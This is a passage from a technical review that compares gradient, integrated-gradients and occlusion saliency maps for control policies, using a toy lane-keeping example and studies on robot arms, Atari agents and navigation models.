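| IG, average image (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) as baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Occlusion of one region at a time, average image as fill | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The maps disagree even though every number in the table is correct. The gradient map alone would suggest that the policy steers by the background and ignores the lane. IG from black scores each marking five times as high as the background, and occlusion with black scores it twice as high. Blacking out both markings together changes the command by 1.0, ten times as much as blacking out the background. With the average image as the reference, nothing in the frame seems to matter.

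### Where each map samples the derivative

Ancona and colleagues express the occlusion score of a single input as its value multiplied by the average derivative as that input alone rises from zero to its actual value. This makes the three maps comparable. The derivative of the command with respect to the left marking is 1 when the two markings add up to less than 1, and 0 when they add up to more.

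The gradient map uses this derivative only at the frame itself, where it is 0. Occlusion averages the derivative as the left marking brightens from 0 to 0.8 while the right one stays at 0.8. The cap applies once the left marking reaches 0.2, a quarter of the way, so the score is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. IG averages the derivative as the whole frame brightens together. The cap then applies only after 62.5% of the path, so the score is 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5.

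The contradiction disappears when the same policy is given a darker frame. At (0.4, 0.4, 0.5), the markings add up to 0.8, so the cap never applies. IG from black, occlusion with black, and the gradient multiplied by the inputs all give (0.4, 0.4, 0.1).

Saturation makes a gradient too small, but gradient times input can also be too large when a unit has a threshold. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of a unit that outputs $\max(0,\,x-10)$. At $x=11$ the gradient is 1, so gradient times input is 11, although the unit outputs only 1. IG with a baseline of zero and occlusion that replaces $x$ with zero both give 1.

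Saturation is common in real image classifiers. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) scaled photographs up from black and found that, for most of them, the output of an Inception network had levelled off by 20% of full brightness. The raw class scores levelled off too, so the final conversion to probabilities was not the only cause. The paper's hypothesis is that the gradients of important features saturate only after the network has learned those features well. If this also holds for control policies, which the paper did not study, gradient maps would be least informative about the cues a policy has learned best.

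### Redundant and complementary inputs

In the lane example, the separate occlusion scores of the markings add up to 0.4, but covering both changes the command by 1.0. No pair of scores can match both results, because each score would have to be 0.2 and the two would have to add up to 1.0. Ancona and colleagues generalise this with a property called Sensitivity-n, which a map has if, for every group of $n$ inputs, their scores add up to the change in output when all $n$ are removed together. Single-input occlusion has the property for $n=1$ by construction. IG has it when $n$ is the total number of inputs, because of completeness. Ancona and colleagues prove that the methods they studied, including these two, have it for every $n$ only if the model is linear.

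They also measured how close real networks come to this ideal. For each of about a thousand inputs per dataset, they drew 100 random groups of features of each size and compared the sum of each group's scores with the actual change in output. The correlation for occlusion fell steadily as the groups grew. They recommend occlusion for finding the few most important features, and IG or similar methods for effects that involve many features at once. On an Inception network, though, all the gradient-based methods predicted the sign of a change poorly. That would be a serious weakness for steering, where the sign distinguishes left from right.

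One of their examples is a handwritten zero. IG gave high scores to the empty space inside the digit, and single-pixel occlusion did not. It would be easy to prefer the IG map, since the absence of strokes in the middle is a sensible clue for a zero. When they removed pixels in order of score, the pixels that occlusion ranked highest had more effect at first, but after about 20 pixels IG's ranking had more. (The images ran from −1 for background to 1 for strokes, so the zero baseline was mid-grey. With a baseline of −1, the empty space would have matched it and IG would have scored it zero.)

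Patch size matters for the same reason. Ancona and colleagues covered parts of a photograph with grey squares of several sizes, and only the larger squares produced a map focused on the main subject. With two lane markings, a larger patch would also cover the road between them, so it helps to cover pairs of small regions instead. But 169 patch positions form 14,196 pairs, so this is practical only for a few regions that the engineer already suspects.

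Methods that search for a single best mask can hide redundancy. *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) tested attribution methods on an input in which either of two patches was enough to produce the full output. Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the mask of a fixed area that most affects the output, generally selected only one of the patches. Most other methods credited both, but some of these also credited patches that had no influence on the output, so crediting both is weak evidence that a method handles redundancy well.

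Occlusion overstates inputs that work only in combination. Sarpong and Commey use the function $f=x_1x_2$ at the point (1, 1). IG with a zero baseline gives each input 0.5. Setting either input to zero takes the output from 1 to 0, so occlusion gives each a score of 1, and the scores add up to twice the output. The same would happen with a robot that closes its gripper only when it can see both the gripper and the object.

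### When the maps agree

For a linear policy $f(x)=b+\sum_i w_i x_i$, the gradient with respect to pixel $i$ is $w_i$ everywhere. If $x'$ is both the baseline image and the fill for occluded pixels, integrated gradients gives pixel $i$ the score $w_i(x_i-x'_i)$, because the gradient is constant along the path. Occluding the pixel changes the output by the same amount. The gradient map matches these scores only after each $w_i$ is multiplied by $x_i-x'_i$.

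If the gradient isn't multiplied by the input, it can rank inputs in the reverse order of their contributions, even in a linear model. In an example by Ancona and colleagues, \$1,000 that grows tenfold has a higher gradient than \$100,000 that grows by a factor of 1.05, but it contributes far less to the final capital.

IG and occlusion also agree under a weaker condition. Suppose the frame is divided into patches that do not overlap, and the policy is a sum of separate functions, one for each patch:

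$$f(x)=\sum_P f_P(x_P).$$

IG summed over a patch equals the patch's occlusion score, however nonlinear each $f_P$ is. The derivative for a pixel in patch $P$ depends only on $f_P$, so the IG scores in that patch are the same as if $f_P$ were the whole policy. By completeness, they add up to $f_P(x_P)-f_P(x'_P)$. Covering the patch with the baseline's pixels changes only the $f_P$ term, and by the same amount.

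The lane policy meets this condition if the two markings are treated as one patch. IG with a black baseline then gives the patch 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0, and covering the patch with black also changes the command by 1.0. The policy fails the condition if each marking is a separate patch, because the cap makes the effect of one marking depend on the other.

If IG and occlusion use the same reference and explain the same output, but their patch totals differ by more than numerical error, the policy must combine information across patches. The engineer can then look for redundant or complementary regions.

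Sarpong and Commey are stricter. They hold that a disagreement between two maps is informative about the model only if the maps share their reference, path and way of altering the image. They cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 across six methods and four tasks. Their principle is right for comparisons such as IG from black against occlusion with blur, where the difference may come entirely from the reference. But it goes too far when the reference is the same. The gap between 0.2 and 0.5 for a lane marking exists only because the policy caps the sum of the two markings, so it is informative about the model.

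### Choosing a baseline image and a fill

The zeros in the table are correct, but comparing the frame with the average image is unhelpful here. The policy outputs a command of 1.1 for both images and for every image on the path between them, so there is no difference to explain. Running the policy on the average image, which serves as the baseline, before making the map would reveal this.

Shrikumar and colleagues suggest choosing the reference by asking what we want to measure differences against. For handwritten digits they use an image of plain background, and for DNA sequences they average over shuffled copies of the sequence. Bare asphalt is the natural reference for finding out what lane markings add to a road. If the reference replaces the markings with asphalt of brightness 0.2 and leaves the background unchanged, IG gives each marking 0.3. Covering both markings changes the command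 by 0.6, but covering only one still changes nothing.

IG usually uses a black image as its baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues favour a baseline for which the output is close to zero, because the scores then add up to roughly the output itself and can be interpreted without reference to the baseline. This works for an image classifier that finds no object in a black image. It is less convincing for a steering policy, because an angle of zero is a command to drive straight, and the policy may output some other angle for a black frame.

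With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives black pixels a score of zero, even though black can be meaningful content. For this reason, *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) rejects the black baseline for skin-cancer images, where dark colour is a strong sign of melanoma. Occlusion with a black patch would have a related problem, since the patch could add evidence of disease to healthy skin. On a road, the patch could resemble a pothole or a dark car.

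A grey fill is less extreme, but it can look like part of a grey object. Blurring removes detail but keeps the local colours. Increasing the blur moves the image gradually from the real frame towards a single uniform colour. *Attribution in Scale and Space* (2020), which introduced the Blur IG method, recommends making the maximum blur strong enough to remove all information from the image. A weaker blur can leave lane markings visible as faint stripes.

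A random-noise baseline avoids favouring any one colour. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) describes averaging IG maps over several noise images, which gives cleaner maps than a single baseline, but argues that noise is as unfamiliar to a trained network as a black image. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) also lists combining a black and a white baseline, or using the image farthest from the current one. Both options ensure that no pixel scores zero merely because it matches the baseline. The farthest image makes every dark pixel white and every bright pixel black, like a high-contrast photographic negative.

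Changing the baseline can change the sign of a pixel's IG score as well as its size. For example, if a pixel has brightness 0.3 and a derivative that stays positive, its score is positive from a black baseline, where the difference is 0.3, and negative from an average baseline of 0.5, where the difference is −0.2. Sarpong and Commey, citing Sturmfels and colleagues, report that black and average baselines can give opposite signs for most features. They argue that this dependence is correct behaviour, and a fault only if a researcher doesn't state the baseline or presents one map as definitive.

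Maps that differ in these ways can still get similar scores on standard tests. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) tried twelve baselines with a variant of IG and found that their effects depended on the network. On the image model EVA-02, five baselines of uniform colour had deletion scores between 0.537 and 0.538, where lower is better. A blurred baseline scored 0.564, and one made by shuffling windows of the image scored 0.659. The ranking also depends on the test, since the blurred and shuffled baselines did best on another one, called AIC.

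### The average frame

The clearest evidence from control policies comes from Dai and colleagues' study of simulated robot arms. They first made occlusion maps with a local blur and found that some policies sometimes mistook the blurred spot for the target. A high score at such a spot shows that the policy responded to the blur, not that it relied on what the blur covered. They attribute these mistakes to the explanation method and not necessarily to the policy.

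Dai and colleagues addressed this by averaging the frames from their standard evaluation runs and using the average frame in both methods. For occlusion, they replaced a circle with a radius of 5 pixels, about 2% of the 64-by-64 frame, with the same part of the average frame. For IG, they replaced the black baseline with the average frame. The original IG and occlusion maps contained artefacts, and both improved with the average frame, as the paper illustrates with example maps.

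The set-up probably helped, because the evaluation runs placed the target at 80 positions for one arm and 250 for the other, spread evenly over the reachable area. Averaging the images should therefore almost erase the target and leave an empty scene, which is close to an ideal reference for measuring what the target contributes. Parts of the scene that never move, such as the robot's base, remain in the average and can't get a meaningful score.

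Averaging works less well for a car's camera, because lane markings appear in roughly the same part of most frames and so remain in the average as bright smears. In the lane example, the average image still contains both markings at brightness 0.5. The average frame is therefore a good reference only for things that change position.

Expected Gradients, which averages the maps instead of the frames, partly solves this problem. Suppose half the frames of a drive look like the current one, (0.8, 0.8, 0.5), and half show the road without markings, (0, 0, 0.5). The average frame is (0.4, 0.4, 0.5), and IG from this baseline gives each marking 0.1. Computing IG separately from each kind of frame and averaging the maps gives each marking 0.25. The scores then add up to 0.5, the difference between the current command and the average command over the drive. Every baseline is also a frame the policy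 could really receive. However, computing time grows with the number of baselines.

The same reasoning applies to inputs other than the image. To test whether a policy uses its memory, Dai and colleagues recommend fixing the memory at its average value rather than at zero, because zeros might be far from anything the rest of the network normally receives.

### Agreement between fills

Kim and Park (2026), in *IMPACT-VLA*, measured how much the choice of fill changes the results for a robot policy. They tested OpenVLA-OFT, a vision-language-action model, on 30 simulated tasks and divided each task into three to six phases. In each phase, they scored each of the policy's four inputs (an external camera, a wrist camera, the robot's state readings and the written instruction) by how much it contributed to the task's success. This gave 12 to 24 blocks of input to rank per task.

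Kim and Park repeated the scoring with four replacements for the camera images: an average image, uniform grey, a Gaussian blur with a radius of 12 pixels, and noise centred on the current image's mean. Between pairs of replacements, the rank correlations ranged from 0.734 to 0.816, and the overlap in the top three blocks ranged from 0.857 to 0.933. The sizes of the scores depended on the replacement, so Kim and Park rely on the rankings.

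These figures are encouraging, but they concern whole camera images during whole phases, so they don't show that maps made with two different fills would highlight the same pixels. Some of the agreement may also come from the method, because Kim and Park describe only one replacement for the state readings (their average) and one for the instruction (an empty text). But they estimated the scores from random samples, and sampling error would lower the correlations.

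### Unfamiliar images

Most policies' training data contains nothing like a frame with a black disc in the middle or a frame dimmed to 10% of its brightness. Critics of IG and occlusion argue that the policy's output for such an image is unreliable, and that the output may change because the image is strange rather than because content was removed. The robot policies that treated a blurred spot as the target show that this can happen.

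The lane example shows what is at stake. Suppose that the two markings are always equally bright in the training data, and compare the original policy with another that uses only the left one:

$$u'=\min(1,\;2x_1)+0.2\,x_3.$$

The policies $u$ and $u'$ give the same command for every training frame. Blacking out either marking changes the command from $u$ by 0.2, but the command from $u'$ changes by 1.0 when the left marking is blacked out and by 0 when the right one is. The occlusion map therefore depends on behaviour that the training data did not determine. Sarpong and Commey make the same point about masking one of two inputs that are always equal.

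Restricting the method to familiar images doesn't remove this dependence. Both markings stay equally bright along the straight line from black to the frame, so every image on it could be an ordinary frame from a darker road. IG still gives the markings 0.5 each for $u$, and 1.0 and 0 for $u'$, because a derivative measures the effect of changing one marking without the other, even at a familiar image. The objection therefore applies to plain gradient maps too, although critics direct it mainly at IG and occlusion.

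One reply is that the maps should differ because $u$ and $u'$ are different policies. If the left marking wears away, the command drops from 1.1 to 0.1 under $u'$ but only to 0.9 under $u$. An engineer would want to know this before the car reaches such a road. Sarpong and Commey describe a similar dispute over explanations based on Shapley values. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend setting inputs to reference values regardless of how the inputs normally occur together, while Aas, Jullum and Løland object that this tests a model on data it will never see. There is a strong case for testing unusual images when debugging a policy that has to cope with dirt, glare and worn paint.

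Another reply is to make the altered images realistic with inpainting, in which a generative model fills the covered region with content that fits its surroundings. This avoids black discs, but the map then measures how much information the region adds to the rest of the frame, not which pixels the policy uses. If the model uses the right marking to paint a covered left marking back in, the command of $u'$ doesn't change, and the only marking $u'$ uses scores zero. Inpainting suits objects whose presence the surroundings don't reveal, such as a pedestrian on an otherwise empty road. Ancona and colleagues report that a related method by Zintgraf and colleagues, which averages over plausible contents for each patch, was extremely slow and only marginally better than a fixed fill.

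Retraining avoids unfamiliar images. In a test called ROAR, Hooker and colleagues remove the highest-scoring pixels from the training images, train a new network on the altered images, and compare its loss of accuracy with the loss after removing random pixels. Each measurement needs a full training run, and the test evaluates the new network rather than the deployed one. In the lane example, a policy retrained on images without the left marking could learn to steer equally well by the right one. The left marking would then seem unimportant even if the deployed policy were $u'$.

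A much easier way to check a particular fill is to look at the direction of the altered commands. If a robot's hand moves towards the covered patch wherever the patch is placed, the policy is treating the fill as a target, and the engineer should choose another fill before interpreting the map.

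## Which map did best in direct comparisons on control policies?

Occlusion and random-mask maps did better than gradient and integrated-gradients (IG) maps in most direct comparisons on control policies. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because most of the comparisons measured how well a map matched people's expectations, and the methods often explained different outputs.

### What each yardstick can show

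The simplest way to compare maps is by eye. This can expose obvious faults, such as a map that looks the same for every frame, but it is easy to miss weak scores. Dai and colleagues give the example of a Jaco arm policy trained with randomised colours and textures and without joint readings. The policy had to find its own arm in the image, yet its occlusion map seemed at first glance to show nothing around the arm because the scores there were faint.

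Overlap with human annotation quantifies the same kind of judgement. Someone marks the regions that ought to matter, and the score measures how much of the map falls inside them. This tests whether the map is plausible to people, not whether it is faithful to the policy. If the annotator marks lane lines but a driving policy steers by the shadow of a guard rail, a faithful map that highlights the shadow scores lower than a map that always highlights lane lines.

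Deletion and insertion tests remove or add pixels in order of their scores. They come closer to measuring faithfulness because they run the policy, but the lane policy from the previous section shows their limits. Its command is $\min(1,x_1+x_2)+0.2x_3$, and the frame is (0.8, 0.8, 0.5). With a black reference, IG and occlusion both rank the two markings above the background. Replacing the inputs with black in that order lowers the command from 1.1 to 0.9, then 0.1, then 0. The gradient ranks the background first, so its order lowers the command from 1.1 to 1.0, then 0.8, then 0.

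The test correctly ranks IG and occlusion above the gradient, but it can't distinguish IG from occlusion because it uses only the order of each map's scores. If the fill is the average image, the command stays at 1.1 regardless of the order, and all three maps tie.

The deletion test also favours occlusion. If it covers the same regions with the same fill, its first step reproduces the highest occlusion score, and no other map can do better at that step. Huber and colleagues left deletion out of their benchmark of perturbation maps because it was too similar to how those maps are made.

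Adebayo and colleagues proposed in 2018 to check maps by randomising the network's weights. As Huber and colleagues describe it, the test replaces the trained weights with random ones, one layer at a time from the output backwards, and compares each new map with the original. A map that barely changes cannot reflect what the network learned. Passing the test proves much less, because a map of pure noise computed from the weights would also change completely.

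The results also depend on how similarity is measured. Huber and colleagues compared maps by the rank order of their pixels, their local structure and the directions of their edges. LIME, which scores whole segments of the image, did well on the first two measures and badly on edges. Huber and colleagues did not take the poor edge score as a sign that LIME ignores the network, because LIME's segments have the same outlines whatever the network's weights are. IG could have a similar problem, because it multiplies by the difference between frame and baseline, which puts the frame's edges into every map.

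### Random masks against IG in navigation

The most recent comparison covers four policies that steer a robot through a building following written instructions. Makowski and colleagues sampled 200 decision points and marked by hand the image regions that matter for choosing the next move. They compared IG with the Interventional Significance Score (ISS), which blurs random parts of the input and measures how far the planned path changes. The table gives precision, the fraction of a map's highest-scoring pixels inside the marked regions, with ISS before the slash and IG after it.

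| Policy | Top 1% (ISS / IG) | Top 10% (ISS / IG) | Top 30% (ISS / IG) | Top 50% (ISS / IG) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CorrectNav | 0.66 / 0.52 | 0.52 / 0.46 | 0.41 / 0.40 | 0.36 / 0.37 |
| AwareVLN | 0.60 / 0.46 | 0.55 / 0.43 | 0.44 / 0.40 | 0.40 / 0.38 |
| DualVLN | 0.55 / 0.42 | 0.49 / 0.42 | 0.43 / 0.41 | 0.39 / 0.40 |
| NaVILA | 0.48 / 0.47 | 0.42 / 0.44 | 0.37 / 0.40 | 0.34 / 0.37 |

ISS does clearly better than IG in the top 1% for three of the policies. For NaVILA, the two are nearly equal in the top 1%, and IG does better from the top 10% onwards. IG also does slightly better at 50% for CorrectNav and DualVLN.

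Differences of 0.01 or 0.02 mean little with 200 decision points. Precision lies between 0 and 1, so its standard deviation is at most 0.5, and the standard error of an average over 200 independent points is at most about 0.035. If the two methods' errors are independent, the standard error of their difference is at most 0.05, so the gaps of 0.13 and 0.14 in the top 1% are probably real.

The methods' precision scores must converge towards the right of the table, because at 100% every map covers the whole image. Precision then equals the marked share of the image, which is also the precision of a random map at any cut-off. Makowski and colleagues do not report this share, but the table gives a range for it. For DualVLN, 40% of the top half of the IG map lies inside the marked regions, so these regions must cover at least 20% of the image. They cover at most 39% if the ISS map is no worse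 than chance. IG's precision for DualVLN stays between 0.40 and 0.42, so IG could be anywhere from barely better than chance to twice as good.

Makowski and colleagues found the IG maps more diffuse and suggest that this might be due to vanishing gradients, meaning that the gradient shrinks as it is propagated from the output back to the pixels. Shrinkage alone would not explain the result, because shrinking every score by the same factor changes neither the ranking nor the precision. The gradient would have to shrink more in the relevant regions than elsewhere, or become so small that rounding errors matter. Their formula also applies IG to the embeddings (the vectors that represent image patches inside the model), so the gradient does not have to be propagated all the way back to the pixels.

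The result may also reflect the difference in explained output described in the first section. Small changes in the model's confidence affect IG but not ISS, which responds only if the planned moves change. These policies choose among only four moves: forward, left, right and stop. When Makowski and colleagues deleted words from the instructions in a related test, the ISS scores were all zero for 3% of samples with NaVILA and 48% with AwareVLN. A score unaffected by small changes in confidence will tend to give a more concentrated map, even if both methods are working correctly. In DualVLN, a separate module also generates the movements, so the language model's token probabilities are only indirectly related to what the robot does.

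The annotations can't show which map is more faithful. From precisions of roughly 40 to 60%, Makowski and colleagues conclude that the policies are about equally sensitive to cues people consider relevant and irrelevant. If they are right, part of IG's spread could accurately describe the policy.

### Early comparisons by eye

Dai and colleagues compared IG, occlusion and Grad-CAM on policies for the Fetch and Jaco arms. Grad-CAM weights the feature maps of a convolutional layer by their average gradients, adds them up and keeps the positive part. The researchers wrote that occlusion "subjectively works best overall", and they used only occlusion for the rest of their saliency analysis.

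IG and occlusion both used the average frame as their reference, which removes one common source of disagreement. But the occlusion score measured the change in all the logits together, while IG differentiates a single number, so the two maps probably explained different outputs. Dai and colleagues did not test plain gradient maps, so their preference for occlusion is not evidence against plain gradients.

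Rosynski and colleagues tested only gradient-based methods, and did not include IG or occlusion. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient map that discards negative gradients at each ReLU during the backward pass, gave their best results on Breakout and Seaquest. It highlighted most of the relevant objects, and the highlights were visible in most frames of a video. Plain gradient maps were much noisier.

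Guided backpropagation also helped Rosynski and colleagues find programming errors. One Seaquest agent scored 3,000 to 3,500 points, about as many as a comparable network, so the fault was not apparent from its score. But the maps for its value estimate showed strong but chaotic gradients, which led them to a wrongly connected layer and a mistake in how the network merged two of its parts. Finding these errors is better evidence that a map is useful than how the map looks, although it does not show that each highlighted pixel mattered.

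Adebayo and colleagues found that guided backpropagation on image classifiers behaves much like an edge detector, reconstructing part of the image regardless of what the network has learned. Rosynski and colleagues dispute this for game agents, pointing out that their maps became clearer with training and differed between the value and advantage parts of a network.

Rosynski and colleagues combined guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM and found that this gave the most readable maps of a Seaquest agent after only 325 episodes of training, when most of its actions had been random. For the same type of agent after 5,300 episodes, the maps showed no visible highlights. They interpret the early maps as a sign that the network had begun to recognise objects. But a map that mostly reproduces the image would also look clear that early, which is a reason for caution. Randomising the network's weights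 would help to distinguish the two explanations.

### Perturbation maps of Atari agents

Huber and colleagues compared five kinds of perturbation map on agents for four Atari games, using 1,000 states from each game. They used weight randomisation and insertion tests instead of visual judgement. The insertion test started from a fully altered frame and restored 84 pixels at a time (about 1.2% of the frame), highest-scoring first.

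They ran the test with two fills, black and random noise, and measured the chosen action's Q-value, which mostly reflects how good the situation is, and its advantage over the other actions. The table gives average scores for two of the games, and higher is better. Occlusion here means black squares, and blur is the method of Greydanus and colleagues. SARFA, which weights changes by their relevance to the chosen action, also used black patches. RISE uses random masks.

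| Test fill | Map | Pac-Man, Q-value | Pac-Man, advantage | Frostbite, Q-value | Frostbite, advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Occlusion | 3.08 | 1.23 | 5.65 | 0.59 |
| | Blur | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| | SARFA | 0.83 | 1.70 | 1.53 | 1.22 |
| | *RISE* | 1.01 | 0.21 | 2.40 | 0.25 |
| | Random map | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.51 | 0.16 |
| Noise | Occlusion | 0.54 | −0.52 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| | Blur | 0.75 | −0.03 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
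| | SARFA | 0.76 | −0.74 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| | *RISE* | 1.10 | −0.01 | 0.92 | 0.35 |
| | Random map | 0.85 | −0.22 | 0.88 | 0.40 |

With the black fill, occlusion did best on the Q-value and SARFA did best on the advantage. With the noise fill, both fell to about the level of a random map or below. In Frostbite and Space Invaders, a random map scored higher on the advantage than every method in the main comparison.

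The scores depended heavily on the fill used to make the map. When Huber and colleagues switched occlusion from black to grey squares, its Q-value score in the Pac-Man noise test rose from 0.54 to 2.98. SARFA's advantage score rose from −0.74 to 1.12 when it used blur instead of black. But both methods fell to about the level of a random map in the black test. Most of these patterns did not hold in Breakout, where LIME did best on most measures.

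Huber and colleagues conclude that no single method suits every situation. Their benchmark contains no gradient or IG maps, but it suggests a risk in adding them. An insertion test with a black fill could favour black-square occlusion over the gradient because the test and the map use the same alteration. IG with a black baseline could get a similar advantage. A ranking is much more convincing if it holds for several fills.

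### Gradient, IG and blur maps of one policy

In *Policy Distillation with Selective Input Gradient Regularization for Efficient Interpretability*, Xing, Nagata and colleagues (2022) scored all three kinds of map on the same policy. The policy controls a red agent in an 8-by-8 grid world, which has to pick up a green object and ignore a yellow and a blue one. It succeeded every time.

They collected 10,000 frames and counted the agent and the green object as important and the empty black tiles as unimportant. They left out the walls and the other two objects because their influence was uncertain. The AUC in the table is the probability that a randomly chosen important pixel scores higher than a randomly chosen unimportant one. The share is the fraction of the total score on important pixels, calculated from the average amounts they report for the two groups.

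| Map | Share on important pixels | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 11% | 0.686 |
| Gradient | 17% | 0.840 |
| IG (50 steps) | 23% | 0.900 |
| SARFA | 58% | 0.895 |
| Blur | 53% | 0.989 |
| *SmoothGrad* with guided backpropagation | 49% | 0.991 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70% | 0.993 |

The gradient and IG maps of this policy were both noisy, though IG was somewhat better. Blur maps did much better than either. Like blur, SARFA alters the image, but its AUC was slightly below IG's. SARFA scored higher than blur on the share but much lower on AUC, so two measures based on the same annotation can disagree. Guided backpropagation did best on both measures, but Adebayo and colleagues found it insensitive to what an image classifier had learned.

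This annotation is better justified than most, because a policy that always succeeds with objects in varying positions must find both the agent and the target. It is less fair on empty tiles. A blur map gives evenly black tiles low scores whatever the policy computes, while a gradient map shows what would happen if a tile became slightly greener. A policy that searches for a green object should be sensitive to green appearing on an empty tile, but under this annotation that sensitivity counts as an error.

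The explained outputs differ as well. The blur maps that Xing and colleagues use for training measure the divergence between the action probabilities before and after blurring. Their formula for the gradient map takes the size of

$$\sum_a p_a\,\frac{\partial p_a}{\partial x_i}=\frac12\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_i}\sum_a p_a^2,$$

where $p_a$ is the probability of action $a$. The sum of squared probabilities is high when the policy strongly prefers one action, so this map explains the policy's confidence and not its choice. With two actions of probability $p$ and $1-p$, the formula gives $(2p-1)\,\partial p/\partial x_i$, which is zero for every pixel when the actions are equally likely. A divergence map can still show which pixels would tip the balance.

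Xing and colleagues state the number of IG steps but not the baseline image. The omission matters in this task because a black baseline would give every fully black pixel a score of zero.

They also compared maps by eye on Breakout and in the driving simulator CARLA. The driving policy's plain gradient maps looked nearly the same in every frame, with high scores in the middle of the image, whereas the blur maps highlighted nearby vehicles and the kerb. But a blur map took 0.97 seconds to compute, compared with 0.0021 seconds for a gradient map. A new frame arrived every 0.05 seconds, so about 19 more frames had arrived by the time each blur map was ready. IG with 50 steps would take about 0.1 seconds, or two frames, if it computed its gradients one after another at the same speed as the gradient map.

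To combine clear maps with fast computation, Xing and colleagues train a new policy:

1. Make blur maps of the original policy for a set of recorded frames (1,000 for the grid world, 2,500 for driving).
2. Train a new network to output the same action probabilities as the original.
3. At the same time, penalise the new network's gradient at every pixel whose blur score is at most 10% of the map's maximum.

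In symbols, the training minimises

$$\frac1N\sum_{i:\,B_i\le 0.1} G_i+\alpha D,$$

where $B_i$ is the original policy's blur score at pixel $i$ and $G_i$ the new policy's gradient score, both scaled to a maximum of 1. $N$ is the number of pixels, $D$ is the divergence between the two policies' action probabilities, and $\alpha$ sets how much weight the copying gets.

The new policy performed about as well as the original. Its gradient maps had an AUC of 0.997 and put no measurable score on empty tiles. The training forced the gradients to match blur maps, so this result is not independent support for blur maps. It also doesn't show that the original gradient maps were wrong. The new policy was much more robust to four kinds of adversarial attack, while copying alone improved robustness only slightly. The training therefore changed how the policy responds to small alterations of the image,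 which suggests that at least some of the original speckle was real sensitivity that an attacker could exploit.

### Pong agents and the size of objects

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found no such advantage for a perturbation method. They trained 50 agents on each of three versions of Pong and measured how much of each map's total score fell on the balls, paddles and score displays. In the gradient, SmoothGrad and blur maps, more than 60% of the total fell on the background. Layer-wise relevance propagation had the largest share on objects, which is partly why they chose it as their main method.

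This measure penalizes occlusion and blur maps when objects are small. With an 8-pixel patch, a ball two pixels wide appears on the map as a blob nine pixels wide. If the blob is evenly bright, only 4 of its 81 pixels lie on the ball, so 95% of the score falls on the background even though the map highlights the right object. In the grid world of Xing and colleagues, objects fill whole tiles, which may be one reason blur did so much better there.

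The methods agreed more when Beylier and colleagues added up the scores for each object over many frames and compared agents. In Breakout, all four kinds of map put much more weight on the bricks for agents trained with the DQN or QR-DQN algorithm than for agents trained with A2C or PPO. In the Pong versions with two balls, the maps also agreed on which ball had the higher score.

The sizes of the scores were less consistent. *SmoothGrad* gave the bricks more weight than the other methods did for A2C and PPO agents. In Pong, all the methods except relevance propagation gave more weight to the agent's score display. Beylier and colleagues suggest that blurry maps spread part of the paddle's score onto the display when the paddle is close to it. So even a noisy map can be good enough to compare two agents, if both agents' maps use the same method and the same frames. Beylier and colleagues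 did not test IG.

### Contrasts without a test on equal terms

None of these studies compares IG with occlusion using the same output, reference and resolution. Dai and colleagues used the same reference for both but judged the maps by eye, while Makowski and colleagues used a numerical measure but explained different outputs. Plain gradient maps have been tested even less. Xing and colleagues scored them against objects they assumed were important, and Beylier and colleagues measured their overlap with objects, but neither group ran a deletion or insertion test on them.

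The numerical comparisons between gradient, IG and perturbation maps in these studies all use policies that choose among discrete actions, so they do not test the maps on continuous commands. Measures such as precision and AUC also do not test whether a map gets the sign of a score right, which matters for steering.

A fairer comparison would use all three methods to explain the same signed steering angle. IG and occlusion would share a reference image, and the gradient would be multiplied by the difference between the frame and that reference, so that all the scores are in degrees. Adding up the gradient and IG scores over the patches used for occlusion would remove the difference in resolution. The test would cover random groups of patches, using several fills, and compare each group's total score with the actual change in the angle. This would check the size and sign of the scores as well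 as their order.

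## Does a highlighted region matter to how the task turns out?

A map could pass that test on every frame and still be a poor guide to whether the car stays on the road. Each gradient, integrated-gradients (IG) or occlusion map describes one output for one image. Engineers usually compute these maps in open loop, running the policy on recorded frames without acting on its commands. A deployed policy runs in closed loop, where each command moves the car or the arm and so changes the next image, and errors can shrink or grow from one step to the next.

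Suppose a car is $y$ metres from the centre of its lane, and at each step the policy moves it sideways by $-ky+d$. Here $k$ is how strongly the policy corrects its position, and $d$ is an error that appears when something covers a certain region of the image. If the car starts at the centre, its offset after $n$ steps is

$$y_n=\frac{d}{k}\big(1-(1-k)^n\big).$$

With $d=0.1$ metres and $k=0.5$, the car settles 0.2 metres from the centre, which is harmless. If covering the region also removes the cue the policy needs to correct itself, $k$ is 0 and the car is 2 metres from the centre after 20 steps. The first command changes by 0.1 metres in both cases, so an occlusion map of the first frame gives the region the same score.

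A region with a high score can also have little effect on how the task turns out. If a brief reflection shifts the car by 0.5 metres in a single step, a policy with $k=0.5$ reduces the error to less than 2 centimetres within five steps.

### Changing the game instead of the pixels

Many published claims about game agents explain behaviour using saliency maps without further experiments. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen surveyed 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency maps as evidence, with 46 claims between them. All 46 took the highlighted areas to be what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also offered an explanation of its behaviour. Only three came with further experimental evidence.

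In one of those three cases, maps of a Ms. Pac-Man agent suggested that it had memorised positions, so the researchers tested this by adding a pellet right next to its usual path. The agent ignored the pellet and carried on as in training. Other claims are hard to test, such as that a Seaquest agent "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues recommend stating which objects are salient, what the agent has supposedly learned about them and what behaviour should result, so that an experiment can prove the claim wrong.

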